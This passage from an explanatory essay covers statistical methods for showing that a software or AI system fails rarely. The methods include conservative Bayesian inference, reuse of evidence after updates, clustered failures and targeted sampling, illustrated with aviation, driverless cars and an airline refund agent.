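By the same formula, showing that a system meets aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years, which is longer than anyone can test. The target is still reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years.

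Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) with a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with the test results. If an assessor starts out knowing nothing about the system's reliability and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion first, or start with a strong belief that the system is that reliable.

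Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made a similar argument in the same year. They pointed out that redundancy doesn't reduce the testing needed, because engineers would have to show that the redundant programs fail independently, which takes as much testing as supporting the original claim.

Fixing more faults doesn't help enough either, because later fixes help less than earlier ones. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly 12-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to failure rose only 3.6-fold.

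Driverless cars have the same problem to a lesser degree. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also gives RAND's figure for showing that driverless cars are 20% safer than people when some deaths do occur, which is about five billion miles.

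Engineers can draw on other evidence, such as a development method's track record, but it is seldom enough to show that failures are rare. If a method has produced n systems, all successful, and the assessor knew nothing about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is only about 92%.

Regulators have sometimes accepted less than proof. British authorities certified the Airbus A320, but *Design for Validation* quotes the head of avionics at the Civil Aviation Authority conceding that they could not fully verify its software. British nuclear guidelines were more cautious. They told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. An airline can likewise limit what its AI agent can access,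 so that safety doesn't depend on a failure rate nobody can measure.

### Why a change restarts the count

The 3/n formula applies only to a system that stays unchanged. If the airline edits the prompt after 29,000 clean tasks, those tasks are evidence about a version that customers no longer use. The edit may have been harmless, but as Littlewood and Strigini put it, the potential harm from a bad fix is "unbounded".

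An airline with 2,000 requests a month would need 15 months to collect 30,000 requests without a failure. If it changes the agent every week, it never has more than about 460 requests on the current version, too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.65%. Running saved requests through each new version is faster, but every version still has to complete all 30,000. A paired test doesn't reduce that number, because it has nothing to compare when neither version fails.

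The airline can discard the old evidence, reuse all of it, or reuse part of it under stated assumptions. Discarding it avoids wrongly assuming that the versions are alike, but verifying frequent improvements then takes a great deal of testing. Reusing all of it is justified only if the airline is certain that the new version is no worse. Earlier sections described many updates that were worse on some tasks, so the airline can rarely be certain of this for a trained model.

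Partial reuse requires expressing "probably no worse" as a number. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced the most developed method for doing this, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

### Conservative Bayesian inference for one system

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify so much detail, yet the result depends heavily on it when a test contains no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) requires only one or two prior beliefs, and the result is the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them.

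For the refund agent, the calculation has four steps:

1. The assessor states a belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Call this rate ε and the confidence θ.
2. The airline states its claim, that the failure rate is at most p = 1 in 10,000.
3. The method finds the worst prior that agrees with the belief. It puts the 90% at exactly ε, where a good agent is most likely to fail a test. It puts the other 10% just above p, where the claim is false but a clean test is most likely.
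4. Bayes' theorem updates these two possibilities after n clean tasks.

The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean tasks needed for the claim of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
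| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

CBI requires far fewer than 30,000 tasks if the assessor's prior belief is strong, and more if it is weak. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern with RAND's problem. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

RAND's 95% confidence and CBI's mean different things. RAND's means that cars less safe than human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of a record that clean. CBI's is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, so it is only as reliable as the assessor's belief before testing. An assessor who is already 95% sure needs no test to reach that figure, so an airline should be suspicious of anyone who claims that much confidence before testing.

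Even 90% confidence would be hard to justify for a language-model agent. Littlewood and Strigini's formula would support it if eight similar agents had all met the target. But showing that each of them failed less than once in 100,000 tasks would have taken 300,000 tasks without a failure per agent. CBI also can't support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, however long the test, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates.

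Failures greatly increase the mileage this method requires. After 43 deaths, reaching the same 90% belief that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 79 billion miles, compared with RAND's five billion. Records can also be unclear about what failed, so *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and using the lowest.

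The worst prior depends on the question. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest probability that the next m tasks will all succeed. With the 90% belief and 8,300 clean tasks, its formula gives at least a 90% chance that another 8,300 will be clean, compared with 50% for an assessor who starts from ignorance. Reusing the worst prior from the earlier question would give a figure that looks cautious but may be too optimistic.

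### When a new version replaces an old one

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends CBI to cases where a system is replaced by one its makers believe is better. The assessor states two beliefs, one about the old system's failure rate and one about whether the new system is at least as good.

Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The two doubts may concern different cases, so both beliefs are sure to hold together only 89% of the time. In the other 11%, the worst prior lets the new system fail every time. Before any test, its expected failure rate is therefore about 11%. Testing quickly rules out such extreme cases:

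| Clean demands on the new system | Worst expected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The result can't fall below 0.1%, the limit the assessor stated for the old system. Littlewood and colleagues can remove this minimum if the assessor has some confidence that the old system has no faults. That is conceivable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor, but not for a language model.

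They also warn against using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. This seems cautious but can be too optimistic, because an improvement may turn a terrible system, which a test would quickly expose, into a mediocre one that passes. In one of their examples, the worst expected failure rate after 100,000 demands without a failure is 1 in 38,000, but using the old system's prior gives 1 in 112,000.

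Zhao and colleagues applied the extension to updated cars. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles without a death that it needed, and the company replaces it with version B. The further miles that B needs depend on the confidence that B is no worse:

| Confidence that version B is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

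If the company has a one-in-a-hundred doubt that B is at least as safe as A, B needs more than a quarter of the miles in the original test. At 80% confidence, B needs more miles than A did, because A's assessment started from a direct belief that the car was very safe, while B's relies only on the comparison with A. If the company can justify the same direct belief about B, it is better off assessing B from scratch.

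A very long clean record for A can count against B because it makes it more likely that A was exceptionally safe, and if B is worse than A, A's record provides no evidence about B.

Salako and colleagues extended the method again in 2021 to more general claims of improvement, according to a review in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2024).

For the refund agent, a paired test could provide the confidence that the new version is no worse. The new version repaired 32 tasks and broke 12, which makes that confidence above 99% if the assessor starts with no preference for either version. But those 44 tasks involved ordinary failures, and if neither version leaked data in the test, the result is almost no evidence of which one leaks more often.

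### What old evidence is worth

In the newest example, from August 2026, a driverless car stays the same while its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, ask how far a clean record in autumn and winter supports the claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 driving scenarios in spring and summer. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9% between the two periods, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that the car fails no more often in spring and summer. They also assume 80% confidence, for each period, that it fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios.

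The paper reports that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can stand in for about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter evidence raises the minimum confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter scenarios add little.

The exchange rate is plausible, but the confidence figures are too high to be true minimums. The paper omits the proof, and the following prior satisfies all three of its assumptions:

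| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Every scenario | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just above 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just above 1 in 1,000 | The same as in winter |

The clean winter record rules out the second row, where the car was safe in summer, but does nothing to rule out the third, where it wasn't. After 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones, this prior gives a confidence of 84.7%. The single-system formula gives 82.7% for the 200 summer scenarios alone, so the 1,000 winter scenarios add about as much confidence as 160 more summer ones would. The confidence peaks at about 86% after about 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls, as in the example of the two car versions.

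Either way, an old scenario provides much less evidence than a new one, and no amount of old evidence can replace testing under the new conditions. The paper leaves changes to the system itself, such as software updates, to future work. These changes may well be harder to handle, because a company can count how often it rains in summer but has no similar statistic for how retraining changed a model.

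### When failures come in bursts

All the calculations so far assume that one task's result doesn't affect the next task's chance of failing. Salako and Zhao list several reasons why real failures cluster. A program may receive a series of similar inputs that it handles badly, an early failure may corrupt its memory, or its surroundings may become steadily more difficult.

They describe clustering with one extra number, λ, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If λ equals the overall failure rate p, the tasks are independent. If it is higher, failures come in bursts that average 1/(1 − λ) tasks. A clean test only has to miss the bursts, so for small p its probability is about e^(−n(1 − λ)p), and the 95% limit becomes

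p ≈ 3 / [(1 − λ)n].

The airline needs 60,000 failure-free tasks instead of 30,000 if half of all failures lead directly to another, and 300,000 if nine in ten do.

An assessor can't estimate λ from a clean test, because it contains no failure that another could follow. In CBI, if the assessor has any fixed doubt about independence, a long enough series of clean tests can eventually lower their confidence, because the tests may have been unusually easy or the grader may have missed failures. A few isolated failures can then be reassuring, because they show that failures don't cluster.

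Allowing for the possibility that the program is perfect prevents the decline, but confidence still has an upper limit. An assessor who is 70% sure that a program has no faults, and assigns a 10% probability to its tests all succeeding or failing together, can never be more than about 87.5% confident, however many tests the program passes.

The airline can avoid much of this problem in an offline test by drawing requests at random from different days and flights and restoring the agent's memory and the booking database before each one. It lacks this control in live operation, so 30,000 consecutive requests without a failure in a quiet month are weaker evidence than 30,000 randomly drawn requests without a failure.

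### Reaching rare failures faster

Testers can draw extra requests of the kind most likely to cause a failure, such as refunds close to the 24-hour deadline, and then reweight the results. Suppose 1% of requests mention another passenger, and testers draw half of 10,000 tasks from this group. A leak in this group gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a leak on any other request gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Five leaks in the risky group give an estimated rate of 5 × 0.02/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. A single leak elsewhere would add about 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, about twenty times as much as those five leaks combined.

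The method saves work only if testers know where failures can occur. Even if none of the 5,000 ordinary requests causes a leak, the rate among them could still be 3/5,000, which is too high for the airline's claim. But if the harness gives the agent access to a second passenger's record only when a request mentions one, the other 99% of requests can't cause such a leak. The airline then only has to show that the agent leaks data in fewer than 1% of the risky requests, which takes 300 tasks without a leak instead of 30,000.

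Another method extrapolates from the worst results that occurred. Suppose in 10,000 requests the agent made 100 refund errors of more than $20, and 10 of those exceeded $100. Raising the threshold fivefold reduced the number of errors above it tenfold. If the pattern continues, errors above $500 occur once in 10,000 requests and errors above $2,500 once in 100,000.

The extrapolation is sensitive to chance. If only 5 errors had exceeded $100, the predicted rate above $2,500 would be 1 in 800,000. The extrapolation also assumes that very large errors have the same causes as small ones. An agent that confuses two currencies could make large errors far more often than the pattern predicts, and a data leak may have no smaller version to extrapolate from.

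Developers with access to a model's output probabilities can apply the same idea to a specific bad answer. They calculate how likely the model was to give that answer to each test request, even if it never did, and extrapolate from the highest values. This helps only with bad answers that somebody has thought to specify.

### What rules require after an update

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, lets engineers treat a component as "proven in use" if its operating record shows that dangerous design faults are sufficiently unlikely. The record must cover a specific configuration used under similar conditions, so it doesn't automatically apply to an updated component. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends statistical testing for software with the strictest safety requirements, but also acknowledges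 that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application. In its guidance, the FDA asks that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

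The EU AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a high-risk system will need a new assessment after such a change. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider set out in the original assessment don't count as substantial.

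These rules determine when a maker needs new evidence or approval, but they don't specify how much an old test should count relative to a new one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same criticism of "proven in use" and of the older principle that a changed system should be no worse than the one it replaces. They write that assessors often reuse all of the old evidence or none of it.
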